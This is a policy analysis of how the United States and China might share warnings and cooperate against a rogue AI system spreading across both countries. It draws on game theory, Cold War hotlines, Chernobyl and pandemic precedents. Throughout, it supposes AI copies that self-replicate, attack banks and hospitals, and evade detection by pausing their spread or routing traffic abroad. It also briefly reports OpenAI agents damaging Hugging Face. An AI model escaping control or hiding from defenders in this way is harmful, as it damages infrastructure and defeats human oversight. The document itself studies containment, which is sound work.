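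Without inspections, each country could still learn something about how many copies were running in the other by watching its own networks for arrivals. In the two-region example, 10,000 copies in region B sent ten new ones a day to region A. If B's population fell to 100, A would receive one about every ten days. A month with no arrivals would be good evidence that B had fewer than 100 running copies, because with 100 left, the chance of such a month would be only about 5%. But with ten left, the chance would be about 74%, so A could not tell whether B had ten running copies or none.

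This check works only if A knows roughly how often copies cross the border and can trace where they come from. It would miss stored copies and a system that had stopped spreading to avoid attention. The check is therefore useful for containment but cannot confirm eradication, and probably nothing else the two governments would accept could confirm it either.

### Promises and changes of leader

A reader commenting on the website Geopolitechs argues that China should avoid agreements that the Americans would be "unable to guarantee against a shift in political leadership". An anonymous comment is weak evidence of what officials think, but recent history supports the concern. Julian Gewirtz, who served in the Biden administration, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Biden's officials pushed to discuss AI safety, but Beijing was cold to the idea at first. By the time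 Beijing became interested, Trump's officials were mocking AI safety and did not want the talks. Gewirtz thinks Trump's officials changed their minds because Anthropic's Mythos model showed that dangerous abilities already existed. After the Geneva talks of May 2024, the two governments went two years without an official AI dialogue.

Talks now have some support in both American parties. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, came out while a Republican administration was preparing its own dialogue. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University also believes Washington recognizes, whichever party governs, that it must stay engaged with China on AI.

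Most of an outbreak would probably fall within one president's term, so a change of leader would matter less during the emergency than before or after it. Joint action requires plans and exercises that survive elections, though a warning requires only an official who knows whom to call. Long-term suppression could last through several presidencies, and a new president might stop paying for it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so a successor has little to abandon so far.

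### Self-interest in place of trust

Advocates of cooperation mostly accept that the two governments will not trust each other. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) calls scepticism about official AI talks "appropriate" but still supports them. Advocates usually argue that a rogue AI would threaten both governments, so each would help the other out of self-interest. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said in November that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its systems "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). Greminger thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals together (2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*).

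Neither government needs to believe the other is well-meaning to cooperate. But a common danger doesn't guarantee that both will share information, because each might benefit even more by withholding its own while the other shares.

### A two-player example

Suppose a system has spread through countries A and B, and each government knows something that would help the other remove copies. Each must choose whether to disclose it before learning the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

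| | B discloses | B withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A discloses | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| A withholds | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both disclose, they contain the system quickly. If only A does, B uses A's information and keeps its own secrets, while A has given something away and still lacks what B knows. Let p be the probability that the other government discloses. On average, disclosing earns 10p and withholding earns 7p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 4p. Disclosure is at least as good when

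$$10p \ge 3 + 4p, \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge 0.5.$$

Each government should therefore disclose if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Two governments that both want to contain the system could still withhold because each expects the other to. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt.

If the lone withholder's payoff rises from 7 to 12, withholding earns 3 + 9p on average, which is more than the 10p from disclosing for every possible p. Both governments therefore withhold and get 3 each, when they could have had 10 each by both disclosing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Confidence in the other side would not change the outcome, because a government that was certain the other would disclose would still do better by withholding.

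If the lone withholder's payoff exceeds 10, the payoff from mutual disclosure, a government that expects the other to disclose does better by withholding. Below 10, a higher payoff for the lone withholder makes cooperation more fragile. At 9, for example, each government would need to think the other at least 75% likely to disclose before disclosing itself.

In the first case, then, the governments can cooperate out of self-interest, without goodwill, but each still needs some confidence about what the other will do. A government could get this by disclosing first. If A discloses and B sees it, B gets 10 for disclosing in return and 7 for staying silent, so B should disclose. A can foresee this and disclose safely. If B would get 12 for staying silent, it would take A's information and say nothing. The two governments might still manage an exchange by disclosing a little at a time and stopping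 if the other did, as long as neither knew which disclosure would be the last.

### What would change the payoffs in a real crisis

A government would be closer to the second case if its secrets were very valuable. Disclosing details of a model months ahead of its rivals would sacrifice a bigger advantage than disclosing details of one anybody could download. The race also affects how leaders weigh harm to the other side. If Trump is right that "whoever wins AI, wins", a disaster that sets back the rival's AI companies brings a benefit, and 7 can become 12 without any change in the danger at home.

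However, a government is more likely to share information about an AI system that spreads easily between countries than about one it can keep out. If A can use B's information to clear its own networks and few copies come back, A gains a lot by withholding what it knows. But if copies keep arriving from B, withholding that information prolongs A's own outbreak.

One government might also expect to suffer less than the other. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia argues that China's central control over infrastructure may leave it better placed than the United States to handle an AI disaster, according to The News International. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that neither government is ready for a real loss of control, but the decision depends on what leaders believe. Suppose that China expects a payoff of 6 instead of 3 when both sides withhold, and the other payoffs stay as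 in the table. It should then disclose only if it thinks the United States is at least two-thirds likely to disclose too. American officials who knew this would be less confident that China would disclose, and might withhold too.

Bessent gave another reason for doubt in May, when he said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If so, China's interest might fade as its models caught up. The Center for American Progress prefers to explain that interest by the Communist Party's fear for its own survival, which would not fade for that reason. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations, and both may be partly true.

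Officials would be most tempted to withhold information early in an outbreak, when sharing it could do the most to contain the system. At that stage the damage might look small and the secrets valuable. Governments have delayed reporting disease outbreaks too. Officials would become more willing to talk as hospitals and banks failed, but the information would be less useful by then.

An agreement made before a crisis could help by reducing what a government gives up when it sends the first message. The payoff of 0 for a lone discloser fits a government that hands over technical details and gets nothing back. A government that only warns that a system is loose gives away much less, and it benefits if the other side then removes some copies. If the payoff for a lone warner were 4 and the payoff for a lone withholder stayed at 7, each government would do better to warn whatever the other did.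 If the lone withholder's payoff were 12, each government would prefer to leave the warning to the other, but would still do better to warn if it expected the other to stay silent.

### Which objections apply to a warning

The objections bear very differently on the least and most demanding kinds of cooperation.

| Objection | Against notification | Against joint action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The warning may be false or late | Yes, but the recipient can search before shutting anything down | Yes, and a false alarm would cost far more |
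| Sharing exposes secrets and weaknesses | Slightly, because a warning reveals that something went wrong | Yes, because a common plan needs technical details |
| Talks may slow a rival | Hardly at all | Yes, if the plan shuts down valuable computing clusters |
| Neither side can check the other's clean-up | No | Yes, especially if the goal is eradication |
| Promises may not outlast a leader | Only if a new leader abandons the channel | Yes, because plans need years of preparation |

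Only the first objection is a strong argument against notification. Technical sharing is in between, since the worry about secrets is serious but the two sides can limit what they send. Most of these objections don't apply to parallel action, because neither government would have to rely on the other's promises.

A Tsinghua expert cited by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggests narrow projects instead, such as ways to communicate about incidents and parallel exercises on AI risks. Parallel exercises would let each government practise its own clean-up without revealing how well it went. The two governments could also agree in advance who would send a warning and what it would contain, so that an official with doubtful evidence would not have to decide alone whether to send one.

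## What nuclear and military crisis channels show

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow built several channels so that neither would mistake an accident for an attack. Washington and Beijing have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. The history of these channels is useful evidence on whether rival governments can warn each other in time, although none was designed for AI. The Americans and Soviets warned each other most reliably over a line their staff used every day. Beijing has often left American calls unanswered, though mostly when it was angry about something the United States had just done.

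### The hotline in the Six-Day War

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments found ordinary diplomatic messages too slow. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a runner to take its telegrams to the Western Union office, and that the ambassador could only hope the runner would go straight there.

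The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline provided for a teleprinter line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government promised to keep its own end working at all times and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any.

The line carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The U.S. State Department's *217. Editorial Note* counts 20 messages by the end of the war on 10 June. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) gives a mixed assessment of the exchange. The hotline was silent for more than three weeks before the war, while the crisis worsened and a message might have helped prevent the fighting.

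The hotline between Washington and Moscow was most useful during the Six-Day War on 8 June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, about an attack on the USS Liberty, an American ship in the Mediterranean. The Americans did not want Moscow to misread the movements of their fleet. Kosygin first learned of the attack from this message, and he replied that he had passed the news to Egypt. Two days later, he used the hotline to threaten Soviet action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting.

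Governments could also be slow to use the hotline. On 6 June, Kosygin's message went out about ten hours after the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, had apparently settled its content. Simon and Simon conclude that a fast line loses much of its value when the officials using it are slow, and that a hotline is a poor way to negotiate. Diplomats at the United Nations did most of the bargaining over a ceasefire.

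One exchange that week resembles a problem a rogue AI would cause. The Soviet press was reporting that American forces had joined the war on Israel's side. Johnson denied it and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials then asked the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American planes in the fighting, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. Johnson's denial could persuade Soviet officials because they could check it themselves. A government denying that it had launched a rogue AI would likewise benefit from pointing to evidence the other side already held, such as traffic records from the other side's own networks.

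Kosygin never told Johnson the result of the check. American diplomats therefore went on rebutting an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

### The 1971 agreement on accidents

The hotline did not oblige anyone to report an accident. An agreement of September 1971 did, and it is the closest Cold War match to a warning about an escaped AI system. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that both governments feared that a malfunction, a human error or an unauthorised act could set off a nuclear war. They accepted several duties:

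- to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war
- to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems, where this could create such a risk
- to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory towards the other country
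- to act, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, so as to reduce the chance of being misunderstood.

The duty to report interference, which binds the United States and Russia but not China, would already cover some AI incidents. If copies of a rogue AI tampered with American or Russian warning systems and created a risk of war, the two governments would have to tell each other, even if neither knew the cause.

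The agreement also requires the country whose weapon is involved to try to make it harmless or destroy it. This works for a warhead, which its owner knows how to disarm, but not for copies of an AI system that are outside their developer's control.

The launch notices have become routine, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still ranks them among the most important tools for reducing nuclear risk. The duty to report accidents is much harder to judge. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are secret, and that nobody can observe what would have happened without the hotlines.

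The two governments negotiated the 1971 agreement alongside their talks on limiting nuclear weapons, while still competing over them. That supports the idea that rivals can agree on warnings without ending their competition. But the officials who wrote it were already meeting regularly on arms control, and American and Chinese officials have no comparable talks to build on.

### The late warning after Chernobyl

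No agreement required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about a reactor accident. Reactor No. 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*. Radioactive dust reached Sweden, about 900 miles away, in about a day. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none, according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. Soviet television broadcast a 14-second statement about the accident on the evening of 28 April.

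The CIA also learned of the accident only that day, first from Sweden, according to an agency memo in Savranskaya (2020), *Top Secret Chernobyl*. The Soviet Union had taken nearly three days to announce it. In the earlier two-region example, AI copies that nobody was removing would multiply about fourfold in that time.

The Soviet leadership kept quiet abroad, and its response at home was also slow, partly because local officials could not act without orders from Moscow. Once the leaders understood the scale of the accident, they organised an enormous clean-up, in which 22,500 conscripts had taken part by the end of 1986. A government can therefore warn other countries late and still work hard to clean up its own territory. If Beijing did the same after an AI escape, other countries would lose their best chance to catch the first copies, but the copies in China might still be eliminated.

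Technical sharing took longer. On 9 May the Soviet Union told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that it was willing to provide information. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) describes the experts' review, which began on 30 August. Information that took four months to arrive could still help engineers make other reactors safer, but it would be useless to someone trying to recognise a copy of an AI system that spreads in hours.

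The accident did lead governments to adopt a treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), five months later. If an accident may send a significant amount of radiation into another country, the state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith". It must then promptly share whatever it knows about the cause, the release and the likely course of the accident, and update this information as the emergency develops. Every member must also have a contact point that is always available.

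China signed the Early Notification Convention, with a reservation, on the day it opened for signature. China is now one of 136 parties, along with the United States and Russia, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. It has thus accepted that a government must promptly warn others when a nuclear accident on its territory may harm them.

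A treaty does not make a government admit to an accident, however. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in southwestern Russia, but Russian officials denied responsibility, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). The amounts were too small to endanger the public, so Russia might not have been required to notify anyone even if the scientists were right. An AI developer or its government could similarly argue that it had no duty to report an outbreak early on, when a handful of copies had done little damage.

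### The risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union built their most reliable channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in 1987. Four years earlier, a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, discuss nuclear doctrine and keep in touch during acts of nuclear terrorism. The two governments agreed to a narrower role, and the centres mainly exchange the notifications that other agreements require.

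Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that starting modestly let the centres take on more work over time. The centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year, and later handled more than 25,000 under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. American staff are on duty 24 hours a day, translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the agencies that need them. The two sides test the line every two hours.

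Gottemoeller and Zhukov admit that there is little public evidence on whether the centres have prevented an accidental war. They rely mainly on two episodes. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's direct line to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". A government isolating its military networks to fight a rogue AI would want to send a very similar message.

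In the other episode, the warning did not go through the centres. In 1995, Norwegian scientists gave the Russian foreign ministry timely notice that they would launch a research rocket. For reasons that are still unclear, the notice never reached the operators of Russia's early warning system. Those operators detected the rocket, and for several minutes President Boris Yeltsin and the top commanders considered whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike.

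The centres also kept operating when relations were very bad. In roughly the year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both sides kept the line open and committed to continue giving notice of missile launches.

The United States and Russia have used the American centre much less for incidents that resemble an AI escape. It has handled notifications about cyber incidents since 2013. Its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov data showing 26 such notifications between 2017 and 2022, including exchanges with other countries, compared with nearly 12,900 under New START. The treaty specified exactly what both sides had to report and when. Cyber incidents are harder to define, and a government may not want to reveal that it has noticed one.

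### American calls to Beijing

Crisis channels between Washington and Beijing have a much weaker record. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001. Most of the later cases involve the militaries.

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
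| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls went unanswered |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collide near Hainan | Calls went unanswered |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | The phone "just rang"; officials spoke about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | Chinese commanders fear a surprise American attack | The top American general reportedly reassured his counterpart |
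| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China left the defence link dormant and cancelled other military talks |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call |

The 2020 call is the main success. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley reportedly used the defence link to promise that an American attack would not come as a surprise. The promise was a reassurance about intentions, like Armitage's message in 2001, and it apparently got through.

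The defence link requires 48 hours' notice for ordinary calls. Elmgren and Koh describe this as a requirement of the link in general, which would make it useless in a fast outbreak, but Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) points out that nothing in the 2008 agreement prevents officials from talking immediately. A later annex allows either side to request a crisis call without notice and asks the other to answer the request within 24 hours. Either side can also substitute another official if the right one is unavailable. But the annex is voluntary, and 24 hours is still a long time to wait if copies of the AI system are spreading.

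Within hours of shooting down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon asked China for a call. China's defence ministry said it refused because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere", so the notice period was not the problem. An American defence official later said this was far from the first refusal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says*.

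### Regular talks on safety at sea

The two militaries have done better at regular meetings. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, their officers discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren recommend the agreement as a model for talks on AI incidents, because it suggests that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

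The agreement lasted, but with interruptions. China cancelled its meetings too after Pelosi's visit in August 2022. They had restarted by April 2024, according to a Pentagon account of a call between the two defence ministers that month. The agreement therefore survived the crisis but did not keep the two sides meeting during it.

This makes it a good precedent for the slower parts of cooperation, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident or reviewing one afterwards. It provides little evidence that Beijing would answer a warning on the first day of an outbreak.

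### Whether silence is a tactic

Supporters of an AI crisis channel with China can reasonably say that the United States and the Soviet Union set up crisis channels despite greater hostility. In the autumn of 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and Moscow misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike. Four years later, the two governments agreed to set up the risk reduction centres. Ruhl concedes that China has ignored crisis lines, but sees this as a stronger reason to build the habit of using them.

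Sceptics doubt that Beijing wants to use crisis channels routinely. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure. Michael Green, who advised two presidents on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese military "has never been interested in these channels". Chinese leaders suspect that Washington uses hotlines to escape the consequences of its own provocations. They may consider it sensible to refuse a call if they think it will make American surveillance flights or ships near China safer.

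Elmgren and Koh worry that China may demand concessions for joining an AI channel, as it has for earlier ones. They think China would have less reason to do so if both governments felt equally threatened.

A less calculating explanation for the silence is that Beijing makes decisions slowly, as Carla Freeman expects it to. A former Pentagon official responsible for China, quoted by VOA (2023), said that Chinese officials compare notes and agree on a message before they will schedule a call. Soviet leaders were slow to decide for similar reasons in 1967, though they did use the hotline.

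Both explanations are probably right some of the time. The refusal in 2023 was plainly political, because the ministry gave a political reason. The day's delay in 2009 could have had either cause. Refusing a call is a useful tactic only while the caller wants the conversation more. In an AI outbreak, an American official might be calling with a way to recognise copies that were attacking Chinese banks, and refusing that call would hurt China. But if Chinese officials need a day or more to agree on an answer, they may need that long even when they badly want the information.

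In most of these crises, Beijing also had a grievance against the caller. An American AI that broke into Chinese hospitals' computer systems would create a new grievance, so relations might be tense even if the caller had useful information to share.

Still, a warning can work without a conversation. When Austin tried to call in 2023, his counterpart could prevent the conversation by declining to join. Armitage's message in 2001 was a few lines of text, and it was useful once Russian officials had read it. A written warning to a Chinese centre staffed around the clock could work the same way, provided the staff were allowed to pass it on without waiting for their leaders to approve a reply.

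That condition may be hard to meet. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the United States, recalls that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. On sensitive subjects, he recalls, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened. Gottemoeller and Zhukov likewise describe a Chinese government unused to routine messages that senior officials do not oversee.

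*A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023) recommends building trust first and reserving the hotline for true emergencies. The Cold War evidence supports regular use instead. The risk reduction centres handled thousands of routine messages, so they had trained staff and a working line when an urgent one came. Sedney's experience suggests, though, that practice calls do little good if the people who answer have no authority.

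China does exchange military notifications with Russia, which it trusts more than the United States. The two countries have an agreement on giving notice of missile launches. Under agreements from 1996 and 1997 with Russia and three Central Asian states, China also exchanges data on forces near their borders and accepts inspections. So the Chinese system can handle routine warnings, but whether to exchange them with Washington is a political decision.

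### Warheads and copies

A warhead stays where it is until somebody fires or moves it, and the government that owns it usually knows how many it has. A copy of an AI system can move by itself and may have no owner who knows about it, so it may be unclear who has to give the warning. In July, OpenAI's agents caused damage at Hugging Face, and for days neither company knew that it should call the other.

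The 1971 agreement partly solves this by requiring countries to report interference even when they don't know its source. The Chernobyl convention puts the duty to report on the country where the accident happened. The 1971 agreement is the better model for an escaped AI, because a Chinese cloud company that found a copy would have something useful to report wherever the copy came from.

Copies of an AI system would also be harder to detect from abroad than a missile or a nuclear accident. Radar can detect a missile, and Moscow could not have hidden Chernobyl for long because Sweden could measure the fallout and trace it to its source. Copies could delay discovery by routing their traffic through machines in other countries, so other governments would depend more on an honest warning.

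An AI outbreak could also continue for weeks, with new signatures and new groups of infected machines every few days, whereas a missile crisis may last minutes and a single message in that time can prevent a war. The Chernobyl convention is therefore a closer match than a hotline, because it requires states to keep sending updates.

These channels are weakest as evidence about joint action, because they help governments avoid misreading each other but do not remove the danger itself. After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet crews cleaned up around the reactor while Sweden restricted food and tested it for radiation, without a common plan. This could work partly because radioactive dust decays and does not reproduce. If copies of an AI system were multiplying in China, however, other countries would need Chinese defenders to remove them faster than they spread.

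## What pandemics show about early warning and closed borders

A spreading AI system is more like a disease outbreak than like a missile launch or a reactor accident, because each case can cause others and any country can reinfect its neighbours. SARS and COVID-19 both began in China, and both times the rest of the world got important information late. Closing borders mostly delayed COVID-19, though New Zealand did much better. Smallpox is the only human disease that governments have eradicated, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the effort.

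### SARS and the duty to report

The first known patient with SARS, a severe pneumonia, fell ill in China's Guangdong province on 16 November 2002. According to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010), the provincial government told Beijing about the outbreak twelve weeks later, on 8 February 2003. On 14 February the health ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) that the disease was under control. A week later, an infected traveller from Guangdong arrived at a Hong Kong hotel, and the virus began to spread around the world.

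The Chinese government did not let a WHO team investigate SARS in Guangdong until April. On 8 April a retired surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told *Time* magazine that Beijing was under-reporting its cases. Less than two weeks later, the government sacked the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the health ministry announced nine times as many confirmed cases as the day before. The WHO declared SARS under control worldwide on 5 July. By then there had been 8,098 probable cases and 774 deaths in 26 countries, according to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*.

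Most of the early delay was inside China. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning before February because, by this chronology, Beijing had none to pass on. The same could happen if a provincial cloud company hid an AI outbreak from its regulator. But outsiders had other sources. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* points out that the world first heard of SARS from ProMED-mail, a non-governmental alert network, a day before the WHO reported it.

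SARS also shows that an outbreak can be contained even after a late warning. The SARS outbreak ended within months once China and the other affected countries were isolating patients quickly. But SARS was relatively easy to contain, because patients mostly infected others after they were visibly ill. An AI system that didn't try to hide might be similarly easy to contain.

China had no international legal obligation to report SARS when it stayed silent, according to *China Confronts ‘New World Order’*. The rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

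The WHO's members closed this gap in 2005 by rewriting the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the main provisions with later amendments. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event on its territory that may be an international public health emergency. Because the 24 hours start only with the assessment, officials who assess an outbreak slowly can report it late without missing the deadline.

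The regulations also let the WHO tell other countries what it knows when a government refuses the WHO's help. Since the 2024 amendments, the WHO "should" do so if the risk is large enough. A direct line between two governments includes no third party that could warn other countries in this way.

A few years later, China reacted quickly to a disease from abroad. When the WHO raised its alert level for swine flu in April 2009, China's premier called a cabinet meeting, although the country had no cases. China then quarantined travellers from Mexico, where the outbreak was under way. Chan and colleagues recount that Mexico called this unjustified and sent a plane to bring its citizens home. So Beijing might well act fast on a warning about an escaped American AI system. But Mexico's experience gives governments a reason to keep quiet, since the first country to report an outbreak may be the first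 to lose its connections to others.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, the first public notice of COVID-19. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* puts this notice about 23 days after the outbreak began, compared with 87 days for SARS. The WHO asked Beijing for details on 1 January and got a reply two days later.

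The information then got worse. Official records show no new cases in Hubei, Wuhan's province, from 11 to 15 January. Wuhan had reported 41 cases by 12 January, while outside researchers estimated 1,723. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* concludes that provincial health officials concealed the epidemic, which led the national authorities to misjudge it. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Other countries can therefore be notified reasonably early and still be badly misinformed about the danger.

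The most valuable disclosure of those weeks came from a scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, whose laboratory in Shanghai had worked out the virus's genome by 5 January. On 11 January a colleague in Australia, Edward Holmes, posted it on a public website with Zhang's agreement but without official permission. The Chinese authorities published genome data on 12 January, the release date given in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. They also ordered Zhang's laboratory to close temporarily for "rectification".

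Laboratories anywhere could now build a test without a sample of the virus, and the American company Moderna settled its vaccine design by 13 January. This is probably the best precedent for technical sharing in an AI outbreak. A short file let thousands of defenders recognise the threat without having to trust the Chinese government, because they could check the sequence against their own patients. The case also supports direct contact between researchers, who may be ready to share before their governments are. But a Chinese engineer who remembers what happened to Zhang's laboratory may hesitate to send a signature abroad.

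### What earlier action would have prevented

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated how much the timing of China's measures mattered. They simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities, tracking how many people in each were susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or no longer infectious. They used mobile phone data to estimate travel between cities and the fall in contact within them. Then they reran the simulation with the travel restrictions, isolation of cases and limits on contact starting earlier or later.

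| Start of the measures | Cases in mainland China by 29 February 2020 | Cities affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual dates | 114,325 | 308 |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer (50–82%) | 192 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer (81–90%) | 130 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer (93–97%) | 61 |

The ranges cover the middle half of the simulations. Delaying the measures by one week would have led to about 3 times as many cases, two weeks to 7 times as many, and three weeks to 18 times as many. With no measures at all, there would have been 67 times as many.

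The model closely matched the reported case numbers in each province. But it used estimates from the early outbreak in Wuhan, which may have missed mild infections, and the researchers could not rule out that the weather contributed to the decline.

These figures estimate the effect of acting earlier, though they are sometimes read as the harm done by Chinese secrecy. Starting three weeks earlier would have meant imposing the measures in the first days of January, when officials knew of a few dozen patients. An entirely honest government might not have locked down a city of 11 million people on that evidence. The estimates also cover only mainland China. Even in the earliest scenario, 61 cities had cases, so some infected travellers might still have gone abroad.

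A comparison between Chinese cities is better evidence on the value of a warning, because the other cities knew about the outbreak in Wuhan. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a study in which cities that introduced control measures before confirming their first case had 37% fewer cases in the following week than cities that waited.

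Lai and colleagues also found that detecting and isolating cases early prevented more infections than limiting contact. Without early detection and isolation, there would have been about five times as many infections, compared with 2.6 times as many without the limits on contact. The Chinese authorities cut the average time from a patient's first symptoms to a laboratory result from 12 days early in the outbreak to 3 days in early February. In the earlier two-region example, Chinese defenders had to cut the average life of a copy from ten days to 40 hours, which is a somewhat larger improvement. COVID-19 makes it more believable that they could do this once they had a signature and the national leadership wanted results.

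China controlled the virus very effectively at home. By the end of 2020 it had reported fewer than 97,000 cases in a population of 1.4 billion, and even if the true number was several times higher, most countries did far worse. But the pandemic continued because the virus was spreading in Italy, Iran, the United States and elsewhere. Thorough action in the country where an outbreak starts may not contain it once it has taken hold abroad.

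### How much time closed borders bought

China stopped travel in and out of Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and many countries restricted travel from China soon afterwards. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effects of these restrictions with a model of more than 3,200 areas in about 200 countries, linked using airline and ground travel data. The team adjusted the model until it reproduced the cases that travellers had carried abroad.

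The Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only about three days, because infected people had already reached other cities. It helped other countries more at first, cutting the cases they imported from mainland China by 77% in early February. After two or three weeks, imported cases were rising again as travellers brought the virus from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen. Tian, in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days*, likewise found that the Wuhan restrictions came too late to stop the virus from reaching 262 cities within 28 days.

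Chinazzi and colleagues then simulated cuts of 40% and 90% in all travel to and from mainland China. The table shows how many cases other countries would have been importing per day by 1 March.

| Transmission in China | 40% less travel | 90% less travel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| Reduced by a quarter | 26 | 5 |

Modest cuts to both travel and transmission did better (26 a day) than a drastic cut to travel alone (35 a day). Halving transmission kept the number below ten a day, whether the travel cut was modest or drastic. Other countries therefore benefited a great deal from what China did inside its borders.

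Travel cuts alone cause only a short delay because infections grow so quickly. In this model they doubled every 4.2 days, so they grew tenfold in two weeks. If a government stops nine out of ten infected travellers, about as many will be arriving two weeks later as before the cut. In the two-region example, where unchecked copies in region B doubled every 2.3 days, a border filter that blocked 90% of them would give region A a little over a week. Blocking 99% would give it twice as long.

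Research on influenza gives similar results. *Lessons from past pandemics* reviews a model of the 2009 swine flu pandemic in Hong Kong, in which cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Restricting land travel as well delayed the peak by about three and a half weeks, but the restrictions never reduced the size of the epidemic by more than 10%.

A delay can still be very useful if a country prepares during it. Hospitals can get ready in a pandemic, and companies could patch their servers in an AI outbreak. But many governments did little with the weeks they gained in February 2020.

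### New Zealand

New Zealand used the time much better. It closed its borders to almost everyone except citizens and residents on 19 March 2020, when it had a few dozen known cases, and locked down the whole country a week later. On 8 June it had no active cases. From then on, almost everyone who arrived had to spend two weeks in a supervised hotel. The virus got in several times, and health officials traced the cases and eliminated it again.

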